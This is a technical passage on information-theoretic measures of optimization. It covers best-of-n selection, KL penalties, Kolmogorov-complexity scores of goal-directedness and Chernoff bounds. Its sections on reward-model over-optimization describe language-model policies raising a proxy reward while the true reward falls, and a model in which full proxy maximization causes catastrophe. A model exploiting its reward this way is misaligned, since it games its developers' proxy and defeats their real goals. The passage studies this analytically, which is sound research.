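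The same formula had already appeared in a theory of bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited time and computing power. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator, which would catch it if it stopped to consider every possible path. They model a decision as a change from a prior policy to a final one. They place much the same requirements on costs as they did on utility in their earlier conversion between utility and information, and it follows that the cost of reaching a result of probability p is −(1/β) log p. The average extra cost of a decision is then the relative entropy divided by β.

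Expected utility minus this penalty is a difference in free energy, which in physics is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Its maximum, (log Z)/β, is the guaranteed utility that would be worth as much as the decision. As β increases from zero, this maximum rises from the average utility under the prior toward the utility of the best option.

The tilted policy also describes a simple search, which helps explain why relative entropy can measure the effort of thinking. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that draws options at random from its prior and stops at the first one that passes a partly random test of whether it is good enough. If the test accepts an option with probability e^(β(u − u_max)), where u_max is the highest possible utility, the accepted options follow the tilted policy exactly. In the two-answer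 example, the agent always accepts the better answer and accepts the worse one 14% of the time, so it needs 1.76 draws on average. The length of the search depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options. In a simulation with a million options, the agent inspected only a small fraction of them before finding good ones.

### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also raise the reward without retraining the model. In best-of-n selection, the original model generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This method is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much optimization it applies.

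Let t be the fraction of the reference model's responses that have a lower reward than a given response. If rewards vary continuously and no two responses have the same reward, t is uniform between 0 and 1 for the original model. The best of n responses ranks below t only if all n do, which has probability t^n. Its density is therefore n·t^(n−1), and this is also the ratio of the new probability of a response to the old one. We can now calculate three scores:

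1. The relative entropy is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln t for the selected response. Since t^n is uniform for that response, −n ln t averages 1 and ln t averages −1/n. The relative entropy is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.
2. The largest log ratio is log n, which the ratio approaches for the very best responses.
3. Yudkowsky's optimization power is −ln(1 − t). For a single response from the original model, this has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat, and best-of-n selection keeps the largest of n such values. We can think of them as the lifetimes of n light bulbs that fail at random without aging. The first fails after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on, until only one is left, which lasts for 1 more. The expected optimization power is therefore 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n nats, the harmonic sum.

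| Number of responses | Relative entropy, bits | Largest log ratio, bits | Expected optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1 | 2.16 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 9.97 | 10.80 |
| 60,000 | 14.43 | 15.87 | 16.71 |

With n = 1, expected optimization power is already 1.44 bits because even an unselected response is better than some others. As n grows, the largest log ratio approaches 1.44 bits above the relative entropy, and expected optimization power approaches 0.83 bits above the largest log ratio. The largest log ratio also limits how much more likely selection can make a rare response. If the original model produces some harmful response once in a million tries, best-of-16 selection produces it at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model gives it the highest score.

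*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the first formula by a similar reduction to exponential variables and extends it to the Rényi divergences. For n = 16, the divergence is 3.05 bits at order 2 and rises to 4 bits at order infinity, so the first two scores in the table are both Rényi divergences.

### When responses repeat

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the relative entropy of best-of-n selection when the number of possible responses is finite. Researchers had treated it as the exact value for several years. In the paper's simplest example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is better. Best-of-16 selection almost always gives 1, and its relative entropy is just under 1 bit, while the formula gives 2.65 bits. More draws cannot raise the relative entropy above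 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit. The largest log ratio and the expected optimization power also approach 1 bit in this example.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) nats times the probability that two draws from the model give the same response. If that probability is one in a million, the formula for n = 16 is off by less than 0.0005 nats. Repeats are rare among long responses but common among short ones. When the researchers asked the language model Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already far too high at about 20 draws. Their proposed estimate, which also uses the original model's probability of the selected response, came much closer to the true value in their tests.

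Mroueh shows that the upper bound also holds when different responses can have the same reward. This matters for tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. If a quarter of the original model's answers are right, the relative entropy of best-of-n selection cannot exceed 2 bits.

### The over-optimization experiments of 2022

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so a policy can eventually raise the proxy score at the expense of the real goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" reward, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this model's judgments, then optimized language models against the proxies. For this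 they used either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-reward responses more likely.

In both cases, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward continued to rise. Gao and colleagues fitted the change R in gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the relative entropy in nats:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

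The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. At 25 nats, the gain would be back to zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at its start, and they did not expect it to hold there.

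Larger reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More training data also helped, though the improvement followed no clear formula, and below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same relative entropy. Adding a penalty on relative entropy during training had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given relative entropy, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

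They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may favor length even where extra words no longer help. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall by themselves. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward raises both in proportion to their variances, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

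### What later work changed

Mroueh explained the square root. The tilted policy gives the highest value of the training objective, so every policy satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ KL(π||π_ref)/β + (log Z)/β

for every positive β. If the reward has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference policy, and we measure it from its mean, log Z is β²σ²/2. Choosing the β that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

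gain in reward ≤ σ√(2·KL(π||π_ref)).

For best-of-16 selection the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.77. The limit holds for any method and for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Rewards with heavier tails can rise faster. Explaining the later fall requires the further assumption that the proxy increasingly overestimates the true reward as the policy moves away from the reference.

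Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that tune a language model directly on people's preferences. It replaces the gold reward with GPT-4's judgments of which response was better. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in relative entropy. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

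The role of training data became clearer in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider responses with independent, normally distributed rewards, of which a fraction p are relevant to any given prompt. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. For a typical prompt it can therefore do little better than choose the best of about 2pM responses, and the gain is at most

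σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted relative entropy in nats. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, further optimization is useless. Data also helps very slowly, because squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, raises the limit by only about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The log M curve fit slightly better than √log M when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M when the labels were accurate. The results were similar for best-of-n selection and for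 tilted policies, which the researchers calculated by reweighting existing responses rather than training new policies.

The theory explains the rise and the ceiling in true reward, but not the fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy that equals the expected true reward given the data. Maximizing this proxy never reduces the expected true reward, however large K becomes. Real reward models are not ideal, so the best K still has to be found by experiment.

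In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a more dangerous case, in which nearly all the outcomes that a very capable agent could bring about are bad. They multiply the proxy reward by a factor λ, which they call optimization pressure, and subtract the agent's relative entropy with respect to a set of harmless policies. In their model, an agent that fully maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. But even if the designer can supply very little information, some proxy with some limited pressure does better than the harmless policies, provided that those policies are not all equally good in practice. The result does not show how to find the right limit on pressure.

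### Equal relative entropy, unequal optimization

Gao and colleagues argued against comparing different methods by relative entropy. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more relative entropy than best-of-n selection, both to reach the peak in gold reward and to pass it. The relative entropy of best-of-n selection grows only with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy reward, and in that comparison reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward.

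Even simple selection methods can differ in this way. Beirami and colleagues analyze a procedure that draws responses until one passes a fixed threshold. If the original model passes it with probability w, the relative entropy is log(1/w), which is Yudkowsky's measure of reaching the threshold. We can set w at 16% so that this equals the 2.65 bits of best-of-16 selection, and compare how often each method beats a single response from the original model:

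| Method, at 2.65 bits | Win rate | Expected optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tilted toward a high win rate | 94.13% | 4.92 |
| Best of 16 | 94.12% | 4.88 |
| Repeat until a response is in the top 16% | 92.0% | 4.09 |

Best-of-n selection performs almost as well as any policy can with this relative entropy, but the threshold method performs clearly worse. Beirami and colleagues note that the threshold method can still be the better choice when computing time is the main constraint.

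The other objection is that a policy can change a great deal without affecting the reward. Suppose the original model begins half of its answers with "Certainly" and the tuned model always does. This adds 1 bit to the relative entropy, even if the reward doesn't depend on how an answer begins. Sixteen independent changes of this kind add 16 bits, more than choosing the best of 60,000 responses does.

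For a known reward, we can calculate the irrelevant part. Let π_β be the tilted policy with the same expected reward as π. The formula behind the maximum entropy principle then gives

KL(π||π_ref) = KL(π_β||π_ref) + KL(π||π_β).

The first term is the smallest relative entropy that could have achieved the reward, and the second is the rest. With the win rate as the reward, the threshold method in the table used 2.65 bits when 2.20 would have been enough. Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure discounts wasted change in a similar way. Developers rarely correct for this "waste," which may include changes that matter for reasons the reward leaves out.

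A small relative entropy can also hide an important change. If tuning raises the probability of a harmful response from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the relative entropy may be only 0.02 bits. Averaging over prompts can hide larger changes, since a relative entropy of 10 bits on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.01 bits to the average.

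## Bits counted over programs, with a charge for complex goals

If we can choose any utility function, every behavior is optimal for some goal. A stone that lies in a field all day does perfectly if its goal is to lie there. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the variables a goal may mention. We can also allow every goal but subtract the length of its description from the score. Yudkowsky relied on the same idea to rule out a particular sequence of coin tosses as a goal. Algorithmic information theory gives description length an exact definition by measuring information by the length of computer programs.

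The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has a complexity of perhaps a few dozen bits, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record prints it. The universal prior gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of typing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of x is the total weight of the programs that print it. By the coding theorem, summarized in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), −log₂ of this probability equals K(x), up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

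### Kosoy's measure

The researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel used a prior of this kind to score agents. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, developed a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they reason about. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

g(G) = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)], with π drawn from ξ.

G is the agent's program, G* is the policy it carries out, L is the expected loss (the opposite of utility), and ξ is a baseline distribution over policies. The suggested baseline favors simple policies.

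For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, this is Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies in place of outcomes. Yudkowsky had already extended the measure to plans, but here a random program generates the random plan. Producing 10 million identical binary digits therefore counts as only a few dozen bits, instead of the 9,999,999 it would count as if each digit were random, because a very short program can print all zeros.

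The 2021 formula takes the goal as given. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, drops this assumption and adds the charge for complexity. One version is

g′(π) = max over U and M of {−log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as π] − K(U, M)}.

U is a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and M is a universal computer whose universal prior represents the agent's beliefs. A policy's expected utility under those beliefs determines how well it does. The formula subtracts K(U, M), the length of the shortest program that describes both U and M. It includes beliefs as well as goals because we could otherwise explain any behavior by supposing that the agent expects a disaster if it does anything else. If one random policy in 2^1000 does at least as well as the agent's, and the goal and beliefs take 300 bits to describe, the score is 1000 − 300 = 700 bits.

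The trivial goal "act exactly like π" now gives π a score of about zero. Only π achieves this goal, and a random program produces π with probability about 2^(−K(π)), which counts for K(π) bits. But stating the goal requires describing π, which also takes about K(π) bits. No goal can give π a score much above K(π), because π is always among the policies that do at least as well as π. For example, a controller with eight internal states, two possible observations and two possible actions needs a table of 16 entries, each with 16 options. The table takes 64 bits to describe, so the controller's score can exceed 64 only by a constant.

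Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces the log probability with the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well. This version is at least g′, up to a constant, because the simplest policy contributes to the probability. Whether the two always agree is an open problem.

### Inferring the goal

*PreDCA*, an explanation of Kosoy's proposal for making an AI pursue its user's goals, uses the same two terms to infer a goal from an agent's program:

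Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well under U].

If one goal scores 30 bits and another 25, the first is 32 times as likely.

Readers of the post worked out why the baseline must favor simple policies. Suppose a program of n bits describes a person's brain, and the person chooses between two actions at each step. If the baseline tosses a coin at each step, the goal "act exactly like this brain" gains one bit per step but takes only about n bits to describe, so its score grows without limit. With a simplicity prior as the baseline, the score stays near zero. The coin-tossing baseline would not fail this way without a short description of the brain, because specifying one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, exactly as many as the goal gains from it. One reader mistakenly thought it would, because each further action adds only one symbol to the goal.

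Penalizing complexity can also select the wrong goal. Another reader compared two goals a person might have: happiness as certain chemical states in the brain, and happiness as the person would define it after much more thought. The first is probably easier to describe, and an average person's behavior may serve both about equally well. If the second takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the formula makes it 2^1000 times less likely.

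Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be stable only for policies with high scores, and says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. Even a perfectly optimal policy does not fully determine its utility function, because we can change the utility of events that the policy never brings about. A reader used this to refute Kosoy's conjecture about uniqueness.

### Short programs that search

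Another reader argued that some very capable agents would have low scores, because a program that searches for the best action can be short. Suppose a 50-bit program checks whether a string of 200 binary digits solves a puzzle, and only one string passes. A policy can find the solution without storing its 200 digits, by trying every string until the checker accepts one. This policy takes about 50 bits plus a constant, and subtracting the 50 bits charged for the goal leaves a score of only that constant. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so the score stays the same even though the search may run for longer than the age of the universe.

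Kosoy accepted the point and called the version without time limits a toy model. A more realistic version would also penalize computation. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, the penalty is about 250 bits for the search and 200 for writing down the solution. The score is then about 150 bits, provided there is no faster method. This would also address the old complaint that optimization power ignores difficulty.

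### Agents and devices

We can also ask whether a goal explains a system's behavior better than a mechanical rule does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare these hypotheses with Bayes' rule. A device is a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent is a goal together with the actions that serve it. If both start with a probability of 1/2, then

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

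where M_g is the average probability that the candidate agents give to the observed actions, and M_d is the same for devices.

Their informal examples come from Dennett. If we explained a falling stone by its desire to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. Describing the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

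In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and made mistakes at some unknown rate. The candidate devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10^14 possible rules before allowing for errors.

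For example, suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an empty corridor, and each move is the single best one for reaching the red balloon and a wrong one for reaching the other three. Averaged over all error rates, the probability of these moves is 1/11 for an agent that wants the red balloon, and about 1/44 when also averaged over the four goals. For a device, the probability is 1/286, because it could have done anything in that situation. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 in favor of an agent. If the same ten moves lead away from every balloon, their probability is about 1/650,000 for an agent, and the odds are about 2,300 to 1 in favor of a device.

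The full experiments gave these results:

| Behavior | Surprisal under devices, nats | Surprisal under agents, nats | Evidence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 28.1 for a device |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 36.7 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 9.9 for an agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 16.6 for an agent |
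| Changes goals partway | 64.5 | 30.3 | 49.3 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 3.6 for a device |

For the wall follower, the paper prints a smaller difference that does not match the surprisals it reports. The evidence is a total for the whole record, so a clumsy agent can score higher than an efficient one if we watch it for longer. The result for changing goals depends on allowing the agents to switch goals, with a probability that falls over time. If they cannot switch, the surprisal under agents is 92.1 nats and the evidence is 39.9 bits in favor of a device.

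The random triangle gets a 92% probability of being a device, but a high posterior probability means only that one class did better than the other. Neither hypothesis describes the triangle well, since treating the four moves as equally likely gives a surprisal of 138.6 nats, lower than either.

The choice of classes can reverse the result. In the corridor, if we allow only the four devices that always repeat the same move, they give the ten moves a probability of 1/4, and the odds become 11 to 1 in favor of a device. The wall follower might have counted as an agent if "avoid walls" had been one of the goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) makes this dependence part of its definition, so that a system is an "as-if agent" only relative to a theory of rationality and a choice of that theory's parameters.

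Orseau and colleagues also consider a version that includes every computable device and goal, each with a weight that halves for every extra bit of description. This removes the choice of classes, but it limits how strong the evidence for an agent can get. One of the devices is an interpreter, a program that reads a goal and works out the best actions. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, describing an agent as a device takes at most 500 extra bits, so the odds in favor of an agent cannot exceed 2^500, however long we watch.

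The trivial goal gives a similar limit in the other direction, though the paper does not derive it. For a device that never acts at random, the goal "act like this device" is only slightly longer than a description of the device. The evidence against the device being an agent therefore cannot exceed a constant plus the logarithm of the number of steps. The logarithmic term arises because the agent's error rate is unknown.

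Penalizing running time raises the ceiling because the interpreter is slow. But the agents' planning is still not penalized, so almost anything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a penalty of twice the goal's length, though they give the factor of two only as an example.

### The algorithmic regulator

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem limits how much entropy a policy can remove by its mutual information with the environment. Ruffini looks for a counterpart that uses program lengths and so applies to a single run, without any probabilities for the environment. The world W and the regulator R are programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a record x, such as a list of temperatures. Their mutual algorithmic information is

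M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

the number of bits we save by describing them together. Let Δ be the complexity of the record with the regulator off, minus its complexity with the regulator on. Then, for some constant C, every pair that produces x has a posterior probability of

P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ).

The proof uses the fact that a description of W and R is also a program for x, so the pair's share of the probability of x is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). We then replace K(W, R) by K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). With the regulator off, W produces the other record without R, so K(W) is at least that record's complexity, apart from a constant. Dropping K(R) only weakens the bound and leaves M(W:R) − Δ in the exponent.

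If a thermostat reduces the complexity of a temperature record from 10,000 bits to 2,000, any one pair with no shared information has a probability of at most C · 2^(−8000). Ruffini concludes that the shared information is unlikely to be much less than Δ. This does not follow, because the bound applies to each pair separately and there can be very many pairs.

Ear plugs are a counterexample. If they turn n bits of random noise into silence, Δ is about n, although the ear plugs have no information about the noise. Each combination of ear plugs and a particular noise has a probability of about 2^(−n), as the bound requires, but there are about 2^n possible noises, so the combinations together are not improbable. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem avoids this problem by first subtracting the most a blind policy could achieve, but Ruffini's formula has no such term.

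### Estimates and constants

No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), so Ruffini recommends compressing both records with the same software and comparing their sizes. But the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true difference. If a regulator makes the temperature follow the output of a simple pseudorandom number generator, the record has a short program, but ordinary compression software will not find it, and the regulator will seem to have achieved nothing.

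Kosoy's measure is even harder to estimate, because it compares a policy with all others under every possible goal. For a given goal, finding a short program that does as well as the policy proves that the score is low, but failing to find one does not prove that it is high. One suggestion in the discussion of *PreDCA* was that an AI could make increasingly informed guesses about the score, as it might about an unproved mathematical statement.

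The choice of programming language makes the score more uncertain. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, but that length can exceed the score. Suppose a robot's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe in one language, and its score there is 700 bits. A second language might have a built-in command for that policy, so that a few bits describe it and its score cannot be much higher than that. This bound still holds, because the translator has to contain the policy. Such a language is contrived, but translators between ordinary languages can easily be longer than 700 bits too.

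## Theorems that connect the measures

Several of the measures quantify how far a distribution must move from a default to meet some requirement, so standard theorems about relative entropy connect them. The theorems below come from textbooks or from the works named, but their application to measures of steering is worked out here.

### Three measures that minimize a relative entropy

Let A be the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, so that Yudkowsky's optimization power is −log p(A). Let p_A be the default restricted to A and rescaled. Within A, p(x) is simply p(A) times p_A(x), so any distribution q that puts all its probability on A satisfies

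KL(q||p) = KL(q||p_A) − log p(A).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when q = p_A. Therefore

−log p(A) = min KL(q||p) over all q with q(A) = 1.

*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) uses this identity as a step in proving results about rare events. For steering, the identity means that optimization power is the smallest departure from the default that guarantees an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. With eight equally likely boxes, a machine that always leaves the ball in box 7 departs from the default by 3 bits. Guaranteeing box 7 or better takes 2 of those bits, and choosing box 7 over box 8 takes the third.

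The result holds for Rényi divergences of every order, not just for relative entropy, which is order 1. Rényi divergences never decrease as the order rises, and at order 0 the divergence is minus the log of the default probability of everything that q allows. That is at least −log p(A) if q allows only outcomes in A. Since p_A has a divergence of exactly −log p(A) at every order, −log p(A) is the minimum at every order. Van Erven and Harremoës also prove a converse: if the divergences of q from p are finite and equal at every order, q must be the default restricted to some set. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 is not a restriction of a fair coin, and its divergence from a fair coin rises from 0.28 bits at order 1 to 0.68 bits at order infinity.

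Two of the other measures are also minimum relative entropies:

| Measure | What varies | Requirement | Quantity minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimization power | Distribution q over outcomes | Certain to do at least as well | KL(q‖p) |
| MEG, known utility | Policy r | Same expected utility | KL(r‖random policy) |
| Least disturbance | Distribution r over outcomes | At least the same expected utility | KL(p‖r) |

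The direction of the divergence affects both its minimum value and the distribution that achieves it. Minimizing KL(q||p) at a given expected utility multiplies the default probabilities p by an exponential, e^(βu). Minimizing KL(p||r) instead divides them by 1 + η(c − u), where c is the required utility and η is the number in Shekhar and Agrawal's formula. If the utility of each box is its number and the average must be 7, box 1 has a probability of 0.4% under the exponential solution and 2.1% under the other. The second probability is higher because KL(p||r) heavily penalizes giving a low probability to an outcome that is common under the default.

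### The Chernoff bound

Guaranteeing a utility of c is harder than reaching c on average. To compare the two requirements, we can define

rate(c) = min KL(q||p) over all q with E_q[u] ≥ c.

If A contains the outcomes with a utility of at least c, then p_A has an average utility of at least c. It is therefore one of the candidates in this minimum, and its relative entropy from p is −log p(A). It follows that

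−log p(A) ≥ rate(c).

This is the Chernoff bound, which is usually written as an upper limit on the probability p(A). Grendar and Grendar, in *Chernoff's bound forms*, give the more common proof. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. Applying this to e^(βu) gives

p(A) ≤ E_p[e^(βu)] / e^(βc)

for every β ≥ 0. The best choice of β gives the same bound as before, since in nats

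rate(c) = max over β ≥ 0 of βc − ln E_p[e^(βu)].

This formula is useful in practice because it replaces a search through distributions with a search for one number. For the eight boxes, with the box number as utility, the results are as follows:

| Box always reached | Optimization power, bits | Rate, bits | Least disturbance, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
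| 7 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | Infinite |

Averaging 7 takes only about half as many bits as guaranteeing 7, because frequent visits to box 8 can make up for occasional low boxes. The distribution that averages 7 with the fewest bits reaches box 8 49% of the time, box 7 25% and box 6 13%. Averaging 8 requires reaching box 8 every time, so in that case the rate equals the optimization power.

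The gap between optimization power and the rate can also be wide when the default distribution is uneven. Grendar and Grendar consider a variable that ranges from 1 to 8 with a mean of 3.19. The probability that it is at least 4 is 0.35, while the Chernoff bound is 0.88. The optimization power of reaching 4 is therefore 1.51 bits, and the rate is 0.18 bits. For a value of at least 7, the probability is 0.03 and the bound is 0.087, so the optimization power is 5.06 bits and the rate is 3.52 bits.

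The bound also holds for actions with uncertain results. Yu notes that the rate is a convex function of c, so its average over several utilities is at least its value at their average. Averaging the Chernoff bound over an action's outcomes therefore shows that the action's expected optimization power is at least the rate for its expected utility. This bound can be loose. An action that leads to box 8 or box 1 with equal chances has an expected optimization power of 1.5 bits, but its rate is zero because its expected utility of 4.5 is no better than the default's.

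Yudkowsky's optimization power depends only on a preference ordering, while the rate depends on utilities. The Chernoff bound, which connects the two, holds for every utility function that never scores a worse outcome above a better one. One such function assigns 1 to every outcome in A and 0 to the rest, and its rate at c = 1 is −log p(A). Optimization power is therefore the largest rate that any utility function compatible with the ordering can give, so it provides an upper limit on the rate even when only the ordering is known.

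### Many independent trials

The gap between guarantees and averages nearly disappears when we measure long runs. Suppose the default process runs n times independently, and we rank whole runs by their average utility. Cramér's theorem states that

−(1/n) log P(average utility ≥ c) → rate(c)

as n grows. The left side is the optimization power of a run that just reaches an average of c, divided by the number of trials. *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* puts the theorem in plainer terms: that 2023 paper treats it as the exact version of the intuition that Chernoff bounds are tight.

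Yu proves the theorem using relative entropies alone. To show that the optimization power per trial is at least the rate, Yu restricts the default to runs that succeed. By the identity for p_A, the relative entropy of this restricted distribution to the default is −log P(success). Because the default trials are independent, this is at least the sum of the relative entropies of the separate trials, so the optimization power per trial is at least their average. That average is at least the relative entropy of a trial picked at random from the run. This trial has an expected utility of at least c, so its relative entropy is at least rate(c).

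For the other direction, let q be any distribution whose expected utility is slightly above c. By the law of large numbers, a long run of n independent draws from q almost always averages at least c. The distribution of such runs has a divergence of n·KL(q||p) from the default, and excluding the rare runs that fail hardly changes it. The smallest divergence that guarantees success is therefore at most slightly more than n·KL(q||p). Choosing the q with the smallest divergence brings this bound, per draw, down to the rate.

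A fair coin that must land heads at least 80% of the time shows how fast the two come together:

| Tosses | Optimization power, bits | Per toss, bits | Rate per toss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 282.6 | 0.283 | 0.278 |

The totals do not converge to n times the rate. Their excess over it rises from 1.4 bits at 10 tosses to 4.6 bits at 1,000. Yu also gives a sharper version of Cramér's theorem, which shows that the excess grows like half the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in n eventually adds about 1.7 bits.

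The exponential form also arises from long runs of trials. *A Maxwell principle for generalized Orlicz balls* (2020) states the Gibbs conditioning principle alongside Cramér's theorem. By this principle, if we keep only the runs whose average reaches the required level, any few trials within them behave almost like independent draws from the exponentially tilted distribution. Suppose a thousand balls each fall at random into one of eight boxes and, although this is extremely unlikely, the average box number is at least 7. About 49% of the balls will have landed in box 8 and 25% in box 7. Restricting a long run, as Yudkowsky's measure does, produces the tilting that MEG uses for a single decision.

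*Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions and the Canonical Ensemble* (2019) derives the tilting parameter directly from the slope of the rate, without assuming the maximum entropy principle. In the eight-box example, the slope at 7 is 0.97 bits per box. Raising the required average from 7 to 7.01 therefore lowers the log-probability that a random process succeeds by about 0.0097 bits per trial.

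The proof uses independence, but the conclusion can hold without it. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem covers many sequences of dependent steps, provided that a suitably scaled ln E[e^(βu)] converges to a smooth function. The limit is then a rate for the whole process, which may differ from the rate for any single step.

### Goal-directedness and Jensen's inequality

MEG minimizes over policies instead of outcomes. To compare it with the rate, let the default p be the distribution of outcomes under a random policy, and let c be the expected utility of the real policy. We assume the real policy does at least as well as the random policy.

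Take a single decision in a situation s, with n available actions. If Q(s,a) is the expected utility of action a in that situation, the formula for the maximum entropy policies gives

MEG = max over β of βc − E_s[ln((1/n) Σ e^(βQ(s,a)))].

This formula is nearly the same as the one for the rate, and the two are identical when an action determines the utility and the situation never varies. The third column of the eight-box table therefore also gives the MEG of a machine with an eight-setting dial.

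In general, the formula for MEG averages in two places where the rate does not. It averages the utility of an action before taking the exponential, and it averages over situations after taking the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, and the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. Both steps make the subtracted term smaller for MEG than for the rate, so

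MEG ≥ rate(c).

The first difference appears when outcomes are noisy. Suppose one lever produces a prize with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. A machine that always pulls the better lever has a MEG of 1 bit, because MEG measures the choice of lever, which is perfectly predictable from the machine's goal. The rate measures only how the choice changed the outcome. It is 0.28 bits, because the prize appears 80% of the time, compared with 50% by default.

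Variation between situations has a similar effect. Suppose a machine gets a prize for pressing the right one of two buttons, but half the time either button works. A machine that always gets the prize has a MEG of 0.5 bits, the average of 1 bit when the choice matters and 0 bits when it doesn't. Pressing buttons at random would win the prize 75% of the time, so the rate and the optimization power of the machine that always wins are both 0.42 bits.

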